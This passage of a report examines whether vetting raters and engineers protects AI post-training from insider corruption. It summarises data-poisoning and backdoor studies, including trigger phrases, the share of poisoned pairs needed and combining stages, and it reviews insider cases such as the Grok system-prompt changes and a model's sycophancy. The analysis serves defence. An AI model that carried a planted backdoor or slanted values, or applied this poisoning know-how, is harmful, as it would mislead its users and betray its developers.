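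A corrupted reward model does not always produce a corrupted model. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, followed several poisons through the full sequence of training, using four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each poison was meant to make the model obey harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. The results depended on which stages the researchers had poisoned:

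| Poisoned stage | Later training | Effect on the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the example refusals | Clean RLHF or DPO | Almost none |
| 5% of the reward model's pairs | PPO | Almost none |
| Both of these, with the same trigger | PPO | Backdoor works, except in the smallest model |
| 2% of the pairs used for DPO | None | Backdoor works every time in the smallest model |

Before the later training, only about 90 poisoned refusals had made the trigger work more than 90 percent of the time. Clean training suppressed that behaviour but did not erase it, since poisoned ratings could bring it back.

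Poisoning the reward model alone probably failed because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the language model sometimes gives. If the language model always refuses, it never produces a harmful answer for the reward model to score highly. This may also help explain why Best-of-Venom worked so well. Baumgärtner and colleagues planted answers in both the fine-tuning examples and the reward model's data, and the attack weakened when they kept the two datasets separate.

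Sanderson and colleagues also tested two attackers who used different triggers and didn't know about each other. With PPO, neither had much effect. The danger is one person, or a coordinated group, with access to two stages of training. Fine-tuning staff are much more likely than raters to have that access, unless the developer uses the same raters' work at both stages.

Other recent results are mixed. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports DPO runs in which 10 percent of the pairs were poisoned. After training, two models ranked the attacker's answer higher in about 99 percent of the poisoned pairs, but one gave that kind of answer to only 7 percent of new prompts and the other to 30 percent. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), however, describes an attack using poisoned reasoning examples that still succeeded more than half the time after DPO on 10,000 clean pairs. That test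 used one 3-billion-parameter model, and the clean pairs covered only mathematics.

The models in these tests are almost certainly much smaller than the ones AI companies now sell, but greater size does not seem to protect a model. Souly and colleagues needed no more poisoned data for bigger models than for smaller ones, and in Sanderson and colleagues' PPO tests, the only model that resisted was the smallest.

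### Narrow triggers and broad shifts

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of narrow and broad attacks in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* They used 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness and three models of about 7 billion parameters. They could make a model give harmful answers when a trigger was present by poisoning 0.5 percent of the data, or about 212 pairs. They chose these pairs by first training a clean model and using it to find the ones with the most influence. Pairs chosen at random had a similar effect only when 4 to 5 percent of the data was poisoned.

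Making a model more harmful in general, without any trigger, was much harder. Reversing the most influential 25 percent of the ratings had about the same effect as reversing 50 percent at random, which an attacker could do only by practically taking over the job of rating. Even randomly placed triggers worked better than reversing the most influential ratings without a trigger.

But some attacks without a trigger need little data. RankPoison made a model's answers longer in general by poisoning 5 percent of the ratings, and Best-of-Venom changed how a model spoke of refugees with 5 percent or less. As with the trigger attacks, the honest data did little to counteract them. Safety ratings carry little information about how long an answer should be, and few ordinary prompts involve refugees. Making a model harmful in general is harder because it means overcoming thousands of ratings meant to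 make it harmless.

On this reading, an attacker has the best chance of changing a value where honest ratings are few or divided. If 52 of 100 raters prefer the first of two answers, three of them can reverse the majority by switching sides. If 70 prefer it, 21 would have to switch. Contested moral and political questions are therefore easier targets than settled ones, and wrong ratings on them are also harder to spot.

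These experiments produced hidden behaviours, biases on single subjects, and simple changes of style, but none produced a model with a new and consistent set of values. For a rater, the evidence therefore supports a weaker form of the first premise. A bias about refugees could still do harm in a model that millions of people consult.

### Why concentration matters more than headcount

Most of the results above give the share of the data an attack needs, and the number of people needed to supply it depends on how the developer divides the work. If 500 raters do equal amounts, each supplies 0.2 percent of the comparisons, and an attack that needs 3 percent takes 15 of them working together. If ten specialists split the work equally instead, each supplies 10 percent, and any one of them could carry out the same attack alone.

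In general, if an attack needs a share *s* of the data, *N* raters do equal work, and each attacker falsifies a fraction *f* of their own ratings, the number of attackers is

*k* = *N* × *s* / *f*, rounded up

With *f* = 1, meaning that attackers falsify everything they touch, the shares from the experiments work out like this:

| Type of attack | Share of data | Attackers among 500 raters | Attackers among 10 specialists |
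|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, DPO, most influential pairs | 0.5% | 3 | 1 |
| The 3 percent example | 3% | 15 | 1 |
| Trigger, full RLHF | 4% | 20 | 1 |
| No trigger, DPO, most influential pairs | 25% | 125 | 3 |
| No trigger, DPO, random pairs | 50% | 250 | 5 |

Real attackers would probably need more people than this, because someone who gets every rating wrong is easy to notice. If each attacker falsified only one rating in five, the 3 percent attack would take 75 of the 500 raters, or two of the ten specialists. Three crowd raters also could not identify the most influential pairs in a dataset they cannot see, and a rater who only compares answers cannot add a trigger to the prompts. RankPoison avoided the second problem by using an ordinary word, "How", as its trigger. One person with 15 accounts would also do as well as 15 conspirators.

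Still, the gap between the last two columns is too large for these complications to close. To judge its exposure, a developer needs to know the largest share of the data that comes from one person, or from one group who could plausibly work together. Knowing that a vendor has 30,000 contractors helps very little.

The developer should also calculate each rater's share of the data by subject. Suppose ten tax lawyers write all the comparisons about tax, which make up 2 percent of the dataset. Each lawyer supplies 0.2 percent of the dataset, the same as one of the 500 crowd raters, but 10 percent of the tax comparisons. The lawyer is therefore no more dangerous than the crowd rater in a broad attack, but much better placed to carry out a narrow one, such as making the model favour a particular kind of tax shelter.

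Souly and colleagues found that planting a backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the dataset. If this is right, having one person write many of the examples is still a risk, and adding more examples from other people doesn't reduce it. A specialist who writes 250 examples a month might be able to plant a backdoor no matter how many honest examples other people write.

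### Bias and carelessness

Training doesn't use a rater's reasons for choosing an answer, so careless ratings can do the same damage as malicious ones if the errors all favor the same kind of answer.

In the first section's example, 70 of 100 people chose *a*, giving a best-fitting lead of 0.85. If ten raters chosen at random click the wrong button, about seven of them will have preferred *a* and three *b*, so the split becomes 66 to 34 and the lead falls to 0.66. If ten of the people who preferred *a* deliberately choose *b*, the split becomes 60 to 40 and the lead falls to 0.41. The deliberate choices reduce the lead more than twice as much as the random mistakes. They can also be concentrated on one subject, whereas random mistakes weaken everything the model learns about equally.

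Raters who share a bias can skew the data as much as a group of saboteurs, without any coordination. If all 500 raters choose the more flattering answer on one pair in 20 where the instructions call for the franker one, 5 percent of the data pushes towards flattery, which is as much as 25 saboteurs could do by falsifying all their ratings. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 disclosure about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, as a sign of the risks in learning from feedback.

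Wang and colleagues, without setting out to, ran an experiment on this. As a comparison for RankPoison, they reversed the same number of ratings at random among pairs where raters had preferred the shorter answer. The result resembles the work of raters who simply like long answers. The effects after full RLHF were:

| Ratings | Average answer length in tokens | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63 | 7.4% |
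| Reversed at random towards longer answers | 74 | 13.7% |
| Reversed by RankPoison | 86 | 9.9% |

The clumsy version lengthened answers less but damaged safety more, because the deliberate attack avoided reversing pairs where that would do obvious harm. Someone who honestly prefers long answers could therefore make a model less safe than a skilled saboteur would if the saboteur only wanted longer answers.

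*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists difficult tasks, a shortage of experts and systematic differences between raters as sources of error even without an attacker. Checks on a rater's identity and loyalty would miss all of them. A competence check might help with the difficult tasks but would do little about a preference that competent people share. Strict screening could make such a bias worse if it left a smaller and more uniform group of raters.

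### Red-teamers, authors and engineers

No one in this line of research has simulated a dishonest red-teamer. A red-teamer who withholds a failure adds no new fault to the model, and does harm only if nobody else finds the existing one. If five other people test the same part of the model and each independently has a 30 percent chance of finding the fault, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. If a single specialist covers a subject alone, nobody else will find it, and rating has the same weakness. A red-teamer whose reports become training examples can do more harm, because that is the kind of access Souly and colleagues gave their attacker.

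Someone who writes a model's principles can aim directly at a broad change. They need no conspirators, and they don't have to outweigh honest ratings in the comparisons a model makes using those principles. The poisoning experiments do not measure how large the change would be. The change would be hard to hide in a published text, and a narrow backdoor would be nearly impossible to include without someone questioning the odd phrase.

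A fine-tuning engineer can make both kinds of change and can hide them better. The wag experiment gives some idea of how much this access matters. When Hillel and colleagues let the attacker write training examples directly, again as 10 percent of the data, the model chose the false description in 97 percent of two-option questions. It also gave the false answer to 93 percent of open-ended questions, on which the attacker who could only vote had failed.

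A rater needs 14 accomplices to reach a 3 percent share, but an engineer who sets the data mixture can increase the weight of chosen examples by changing a number. An engineer who works on both the example answers and the reward model could do alone what Sanderson and colleagues' uncoordinated attackers could not.

Some training for mathematics and programming uses code instead of human ratings to check the model's answers and assign rewards. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves an attacker no preference labels to corrupt. It protects the model from dishonest raters but gives more power to whoever writes the checking code. An honest mistake in that code can also be serious, since a reversed sign in a reward calculation would train the model towards the answers it was supposed to avoid.

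Colleagues may review an engineer's changes, and a model that had become generally harmful would probably fail its tests before release. A narrow backdoor could pass those tests, since the backdoored models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned still behaved normally and scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests. The first premise is strongest for the fine-tuning engineer and weak for a single crowd rater in a pool of hundreds. For an expert contractor, its strength depends mainly on how many other experts cover the same subject.

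## What insiders at AI companies and data vendors have done

The second premise of the argument for screening is that some people who could plant a backdoor in a model would do it, or would let someone else do it. Insiders at AI companies and their vendors have stolen, cheated and sabotaged, but nearly all the well-known cases harmed something other than a model's values.

### Secrets

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found an audio recorder behind a television in one of the company's executive conference rooms in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port, apparently two days earlier. On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording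 Device at OpenAI* (2026). He faces one count of intercepting or trying to intercept private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty, and the allegations have not been proven in court.

Prosecutors say cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to use it. Lacsina describes more of their evidence in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*. Alfozan allegedly used a workplace search tool to look up meeting rooms and executives' schedules. In the last week of September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about continuous recording, remote listening and encrypting storage cards. On 5 October the cameras showed him entering the room and looking behind the television. The same day, security staff found a second recorder, his wallet and his identity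 documents in a bag he had left unattended. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors have not charged the OpenAI engineer with spying for Saudi Arabia. They do allege that throughout 2025 and 2026 he was often in touch over WhatsApp with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial*, 2026). He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Prosecutors also say he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and about who was likely to meet its ministers.

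His wife and son left the country the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for. According to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), his lawyers respond that he had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for a paternity leave of about two months. They also say he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November.

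Magistrate judge Alex Tse first ordered the Saudi former OpenAI engineer held without bail, as Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported on 19 October. The Saudi consulate had offered to cover a bond of any amount, which Tse compared to a blank cheque. On 24 November Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. He said the government did not have a "spy story", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors answered that nobody should presume their investigation was complete, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) reports. The trial is expected to start on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces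 January trial* (2026).

Even if the allegations against Alfozan are true, a check on his identity or competence before he was hired would have shown only that he was a permanent resident who had attended MIT and Berkeley and worked in Bay Area technology for about a decade. Questions about foreign contacts and finances had a better chance of raising suspicion, since the alleged messages began in the year OpenAI hired him, and prosecutors say he had at least two Saudi bank accounts. But many successful immigrant engineers have a bank account and influential acquaintances in their home country, and get occasional job offers. An investigator who rejected them all would reject many innocent people, possibly including Alfozan, whom a jury may yet acquit.

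A rule requiring staff to report approaches from foreign governments would have addressed the problem more directly, but only if he had obeyed it. Restricting the room to people authorized to use it would not have required anyone to judge his trustworthiness. Researchers in DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (2026) similarly called for tighter controls on what employees can access. Former OpenAI staff had complained about loose access controls for years, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls.

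The other prominent theft case has gone much further through the courts. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began stealing three years later, while an early-stage Chinese company was courting him. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded to a personal account more than 2,000 pages describing the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) adds that he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

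In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria upheld the theft counts but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports. Gekker and colleagues cite the conviction as theft for China's benefit, a description that the ruling makes inaccurate. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Chhabria also set the date for the OpenAI trial, and in that case too the evidence of a foreign government's involvement has so far looked weaker in court than in the first announcements.

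No check in 2019 could have found a plan that Ding formed in 2022. The Defense Department's five-year reinvestigation would have come too late, in May 2024, two months after his arrest. Under the Energy Department's yearly renewal, a supervisor could have asked about outside work in 2023, the year Ding founded his company, though Ding had good reason to lie.

Google's monitoring caught Ding late and in stages. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a notes program and turned the notes into PDFs before uploading them, which helped him avoid detection. Google noticed a separate upload in December 2023, asked him about it and accepted his assurance that he was not leaving. The company learned only after he resigned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up, and it then reviewed his network activity. Nuclear programs rely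 on coworkers to report behavior like Ding's, but one of his colleagues had scanned his badge at the office to make it look as though he was at work while he was in China.

### Training runs and instructions

Both engineers allegedly took information from a company, whereas corrupting a model requires putting something into it. The clearest known example of an insider interfering with training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

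In October 2024 ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research project. It denied press reports that he had disrupted more than 8,000 graphics processors and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses, and said the interference had not affected its commercial projects. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Most public information about the case comes from ByteDance or from anonymous posts, and the posts attribute the sabotage to resentment over how his team allocated computing power.

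The intern was an evidently gifted postgraduate at Peking University. A few months after his dismissal, his first-author paper on image generation won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He would have passed any test of competence or identity. If the reported motive is right, his grievance arose on the job, so a background check could not have found it, although an attentive manager might have.

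This case supports the second premise better than the thefts do, because it shows that someone with access to training was willing to sabotage it. But he seems to have wanted the runs to fail, and engineers will investigate a training run that keeps failing. They would have no failure to investigate if the run finished normally and produced a model with a slight preference for one political party.

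The best-known cases of insiders changing how a released model behaved are at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Twice in 2025, xAI blamed the behaviour of its chatbot Grok on unauthorised changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation.

In February, users discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's head of engineering said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. In May, Grok's answers to unrelated questions began to include claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had altered the prompt early on 14 May and bypassed the company's code review. It promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers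 around the clock.

The Grok changes are closer to what screening is meant to prevent than the thefts or the ByteDance sabotage, because a person with legitimate access slanted what a widely used model said on a political subject. But they fell short of changing the model's values. A system prompt works only while it is in place, so xAI could reverse the changes by deleting a few lines, whereas a tendency that comes from training stays in the weights.

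Screening would probably not have stopped the February change, because by xAI's account the employee was trying to help the company and so would not have seemed disloyal. xAI did not name the person behind the May change or give a motive, and outsiders have only the company's word that it was unauthorised. Musk had often posted about the same subject. If an instruction like this came from the top of a company, the company's own personnel program would not stop it. Banerjee and Aarne raise a similar concern about executives who can override controls.

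Ordinary users caught both changes by reading Grok's output. Software that required a second person's approval would have prevented them, and xAI adopted roughly this remedy.

### Who is behind a rater's account

Misconduct by paid raters looks quite different from theft at a laboratory, where insiders have something valuable within reach. A rater has mainly an account, and people buy and sell these accounts.

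For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers used false names to enter the market for worker accounts at companies like Outlier. These companies pay according to the country where a worker lives, so an account registered in Spain or Canada earns much more than one in Kenya or India. People in poorer countries therefore buy or rent accounts from people in richer ones through Facebook and WhatsApp groups. They connect through a residential proxy, which makes their internet traffic appear to come from a private home in the right country. Outlier checks for virtual private networks, a more familiar disguise, but residential proxies are much harder to recognise.

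The reporters first posed as "Bartolome", a man with a Spanish phone number, and met a contact in Kenya who wanted to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. The contact started the registration, and Outlier sent its confirmation code to the Spanish phone. The reporters stopped when the registration required a photo of Bartolome's identity document. The contact claimed to get ten false accounts a day ready for work this way.

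Next, Bartolome tried to buy a finished account, which the seller said paid $35 an hour. He sent the agreed $70, then another $30 for software that was supposed to get past fraud checks. The seller kept the money, delivered nothing and asked for $50 more.

The reporters then posed as "Tudor", a Romanian account owner, and advertised for someone to do Outlier work for 40 percent of the earnings. Six people in Kenya discussed the offer with them. One said he was already working on a Canadian account whose owner let him keep half the earnings, and another sent images showing the Italian proxy address through which he had worked. A third, who said he managed a team, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he could not work out why.

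These claims come from people trying to sell accounts, at least one of whom was a swindler, and the reporters never obtained a working account. The contact's claim of ten accounts a day may be a boast. The complaint about 40 blocked accounts is more believable, because mentioning it was bad for business. It suggests that one person could gather accounts by the dozen and that Outlier's monitoring catches some of them. Outlier would not tell AlgorithmWatch directly whether it could be certain who does the work, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it also watches for suspicious behaviour in real time.

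Verification at registration proves that a real person with a real document opened the account, but not who logs in the following week. A deeper check has the same weakness. A vendor could check the Canadian owner's criminal record, finances and social media, find nothing wrong, and still know nothing about the man in Kenya who will do the rating.

Screening could push dishonest people towards rented accounts. Suppose ten people on a platform want to corrupt a model, five using their own accounts and five using rented ones. A check that catches 80 percent of dishonest account holders removes four of the five using their own accounts. If those four then rent accounts from people who passed, all ten are on the platform again, and the vendor trusts its raters more than before.

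Most people who rent an account surely want only the wages. The man renting the Canadian account told Tudor that the way to avoid suspension was to submit good work, and he has more reason to follow the instructions than a bored account holder does. His case still supports the part of the second premise about letting others do harm. The account's owner let a stranger influence how a model behaves in return for half the pay, and could not know how the stranger would use that influence.

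A large pool of raters also offers less protection than it seems to, because one person can collect many accounts. If 500 accounts do equal shares of the work and one person controls 40 of them, that person supplies 8 percent of the ratings, which is more than several of the attacks in the poisoning experiments needed.

### Cheating and fraud at the vendors

Scale AI, which owns Outlier, has kept its own lists of raters it distrusted. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that the company had left internal documents open to anyone with the link. One sorted dozens of workers into good ones and suspected cheats, and another listed hundreds of email addresses under a title about moving "cheating taskers". Inc. magazine reported the same month, citing documents about a Scale AI project for Google, that the project had attracted many "spammers", unqualified people who sent in gibberish, wrong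 information or chatbot-generated text.

A person who pastes in a chatbot's answer wants to be paid for ten minutes' work after doing one, so none of this required a spy. It can still affect a model, because careless ratings that lean the same way add up. As far as the reports show, Scale AI identified these people only after they had started work, from what they submitted and how they behaved on the platform.

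In early 2026, the chief executive of Mercor, the vendor that recruits expert contractors, told staff that an employee had embezzled company money. The employee was a lead manager on the Anthropic account, according to Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026). Former employees said he had recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in supposed bonuses. Someone reported him in late December, after it emerged that Mercor was paying contractors on several projects more than it had billed to Anthropic. Mercor said it recovered the money and that no customer lost any. Two sources told Forbes that Anthropic had not known about the embezzlement.

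The manager wanted money, and Forbes does not report that his relatives corrupted any data. But he helped decide who produced training data for Claude, and a screening program that covered only raters and laboratory employees would miss him, because an account lead is neither. He put two relatives on the payroll as experts, so he could presumably have put two accomplices there to slant the data. If he had paid them the normal rate, the accounts would have balanced. As an early hire at a start-up, he might well have passed a background check too. Two rules that auditors apply in ordinary businesses would have been more useful: employees declare relatives, and nobody approves payments to people they recruited.

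Mercor's employees also suspected that North Korean operatives had used stolen credentials to pass the company's identity checks and work for it, according to several sources cited by Forbes. This remains a suspicion, and nobody has said publicly what the workers produced. In other industries, North Koreans who take remote jobs under false names have mostly sought wages for their government, and sometimes data.

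Stolen credentials defeat background checks in much the same way as rented accounts. The investigator looks into the name on the application, which belongs to the victim of the theft, who may have a clean record. Investigating the victim more thoroughly doesn't expose the impostor. To do that, the vendor has to confirm that the worker is the person named on the document, for example by meeting them in person or checking their face at unannounced times during the work. These steps don't test loyalty, but loyalty checks on remote workers are of little use without them.

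### Which checks would have worked

The table treats the unproven cases as if the allegations were true.

| Case | What the person went after | Check before access that might have worked | What caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI recorder | Secrets | Questions about foreign contacts, at the price of many false alarms | Security staff found the device |
| Linwei Ding | Secrets | None, since the plan came three years later | An upload alert, then news of his start-up |
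| ByteDance intern | A training run | None that is apparent | Probably the failed runs themselves |
| Grok, February 2025 | A model's instructions | None, since the employee meant well | Users |
| Grok, May 2025 | A model's instructions | Unknown, since xAI did not identify the person | Users, from Grok's answers |
| Rented rater accounts | Wages | None aimed at the account holder | Fraud detection, in some cases |
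| Scale AI's suspected cheats | Wages | A test of skill, for the unqualified ones | Poor or suspicious work |
| Mercor account lead | Money | None that is apparent | Payments that did not match the bills |
| Suspected North Koreans at Mercor | Probably wages | Meeting the worker in person | Colleagues' suspicions |

Background checks do poorly in this table, which is biased against them because it includes only people who got in. If a laboratory turned down an applicant in 2024 because an investigator found something alarming, that person had no chance to do anything that would make the news. Similarly, we can't tell from the removals in the nuclear programs how many disasters they prevented. So the cases cannot show that vetting is useless, but they do show that many serious insiders would have passed it, often because they turned against their employers after they were hired, as Ding and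 probably the intern did.

In these cases, monitoring worked better than vetting, and the most useful monitoring was of rooms, computer systems and payments rather than people's private lives. A search of the room, a log of uploads, the state of a training run and a comparison of two columns of payments each gave someone a reason to look more closely, and nobody needed medical files or credit reports. In Alfozan's case, investigators learned about the alleged messages from Saudi Arabia only after the recorder had made them suspicious.

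### Rare or undetected

None of the raters in these cases is known to have tried to change a model's values, and there is no well-known case of a paid rater doing so on purpose. In the closest well-known precedent, ordinary Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist abuse in 2016, partly by exploiting its ability to learn from conversations. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day. Vetting Microsoft's staff would not have helped, because anyone could talk to Tay.

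Such sabotage by raters might be rare, partly because it doesn't pay. A thief can sell a stolen chip design to a competitor, and working accounts on rating platforms also have buyers. But a company that wanted a model to praise its products would have to trust a rater's promise to make that happen, and one rater among 500 could neither keep the promise nor prove they had kept it. People who cheat for wages also want to stay on the platform, so they try to produce ratings that look normal.

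Insiders can also have motives other than money. The ByteDance intern apparently acted out of resentment, and the Grok employee believed they were doing the right thing. A rater with strong political convictions might slant a few hundred answers without thinking of it as sabotage. A government could pay for a group large enough to matter, and it would care less than a company about proof that the group had done the work.

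The other possibility is that raters do give dishonest preferences and nobody notices. Every misdeed in the table left evidence that someone could recognise without judging whether an opinion was honest: a piece of hardware, a log entry, a crash, or an answer about South Africa to an unrelated question. A dishonest preference between two decent answers leaves no such evidence because it looks like ordinary disagreement.

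Even when a company detects misconduct, the public may not learn of it. The Mercor fraud became public because former employees talked to a reporter, and the customer whose account was involved had not heard of it. A vendor that caught a rater poisoning a client's data would have a good commercial reason to ban the rater's account quietly rather than announce what happened.

A small calculation shows how much the silence is worth. If *n* raters have done this, and each case has an independent chance *d* of becoming public, the chance that the public has heard of none of them is

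(1 − *d*)ⁿ

Suppose there have been five cases. If half of all such cases become public, the chance that all five stay hidden is about 3 percent. If only one in 50 becomes public, that chance is about 90 percent. So the lack of a famous case is decent evidence against frequent, clumsy sabotage but almost no evidence against a handful of careful saboteurs. The people who get caught may also be a misleading sample. A judge called Ding's theft feeble, and prosecutors say the second OpenAI recorder was found in a bag with its owner's wallet.

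For crowd raters, rarity is still the better explanation of the two. They have little to gain, one honest account has very little influence, and anyone with enough accounts to matter risks being caught by fraud detection, as one man was when he lost 40 accounts. The argument is weaker for an expert contractor who writes most of the material on one subject, because that person could have a noticeable effect alone and few colleagues could tell that the answers were wrong. It is weaker still for a red-teamer, who would only have to leave something out of a report.

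For fine-tuning staff, a modest form of the second premise doesn't depend on such guesswork. If the companies' accounts are true, insiders have already sabotaged training at one company and slanted a model's instructions at another. Nobody has shown publicly that an employee trained a hidden bias into a released model, but a skilled engineer could probably hide one.

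## Whether screening predicts who will do harm

The argument's third premise is that screening can identify the people who would corrupt a model. Psychologists have studied a broader version of this problem for decades, because employers want to know which applicants will steal, skip work or start fights. Their results support modest claims about ordinary misconduct. They are much weaker evidence about espionage, and weaker still about dishonest ratings.

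### What a correlation is worth

A test has predictive validity if job applicants' scores are related to how they later behave. Researchers usually express this as a correlation, where 0 means the scores carry no information about later conduct and 1 means they rank everyone perfectly. Most correlations in this field are between 0.1 and 0.4.

A correlation of 0.3 measures how closely test scores track conduct, not how often the test is right. Suppose an employer ranks 1,000 applicants by score and rejects the worst 100. If it chose the 100 by lot instead, it would reject about ten of the 100 applicants who would have behaved worst if hired. If scores and conduct both follow a bell curve, it would reject about 13 of them using a test with a correlation of 0.1, and about 22 using one with a correlation of 0.3.

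The second test would be useful to a shop with a theft problem, since every thief the shop avoids hiring saves it money. It is less reassuring for a laboratory, where one of the 78 who got through could do the damage alone.

### Integrity tests

Employers have used integrity tests more than any other questionnaire to predict who will do harm. "Overt" tests contain direct questions about attitudes to theft, and sometimes about past dishonesty. "Personality-based" tests contain questions about traits such as reliability and are designed so that their purpose isn't obvious.

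*Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992), written for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, pooled 665 correlations covering more than 576,000 data points. The average correlation between test scores and misconduct was 0.47. Many of the studies measured misconduct by asking people to admit to it, often when they took the test. Those studies averaged 0.58, while studies that used outside evidence, such as company records and supervisors' ratings, averaged 0.32. In one group of studies, current employees took an overt integrity test and reported their own misconduct at the same time, and the correlation after statistical corrections was 0.99. No questionnaire predicts behaviour that well, and the likely explanation is that people who were frank on one form were frank on the other.

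An employer choosing among applicants needs studies that tested applicants and later judged their conduct from evidence other than self-reports. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) analyzed 104 studies under stricter standards and found an overall figure of 0.32, again with a large gap between self-reports and other measures. The last column shows the result of the bell-curve calculation described above.

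| Analysis | Scores compared with | Correlation | Caught, of the worst 100 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones and colleagues | Applicants' later misconduct, overt tests | 0.39 | 26 |
| Ones and colleagues | Applicants' later misconduct, personality-based tests | 0.29 | 21 |
| Ones and colleagues | Applicants' later theft only, overt tests | 0.13 | 14 |
| Van Iddekinge and colleagues | Misconduct people admitted | 0.42 | 28 |
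| Van Iddekinge and colleagues | Misconduct in employers' records | 0.15 | 15 |
| Van Iddekinge and colleagues | Misconduct reported by others | 0.11 | 14 |

Ones and colleagues disputed the newer analysis in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012), objecting that it used only part of the available data and included some scales that were not integrity tests. *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012) gave the view of the companies that sell the tests, and attributed the newer analysis's cautious conclusions to its limited scope. Van Iddekinge's team had reported that studies written by test publishers found a correlation of 0.27 between test scores and job performance, against 0.12 in studies by others.

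In their 2012 reply, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, Van Iddekinge and colleagues said that only about 30 percent of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Some kinds of studies they excluded had suspiciously high results, such as correlations of up to 0.80 in studies involving polygraphs.

Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, compared the two analyses on the studies that matter most for hiring, those that followed applicants over time without relying on self-reports. They concluded that the rules for excluding studies, the statistical corrections, and chance were all unlikely to explain the difference. Neither team had documented its individual results well enough for anyone to identify the cause.

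The dispute matters less to AI developers than it might, because even the more favourable analysis found that overt tests predicted theft much less well than misconduct in general. Companies miss a lot of theft, which would lower the correlation, but Ones and colleagues calculated that correcting for even very unreliable theft records would raise it only from 0.13 to about 0.20. They suspect that the tests really measure conscientiousness. If so, the tests should be good at spotting a rater who clicks at random to get through the day, but poor at spotting a careful saboteur, who needs to be conscientious.

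However, Ones and colleagues found the highest average, 0.68, in the most complex jobs. They had suspected that the tests would do worse there because applicants might be better at faking. The average came from only 21 studies, which they did not separate into self-reports and outside evidence, so it is a weak reason to expect integrity tests to work on machine-learning engineers.

### Interviews, clinical assessments and records

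In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a fixed scheme. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues found that these interviews had the highest average validity of the common selection methods, at 0.42, but validity varied widely, with 80 percent of settings expected to fall between 0.18 and 0.66. These figures measure how well the interviews predict overall job performance, and ByteDance's intern presumably performed well before he interfered with the training runs.

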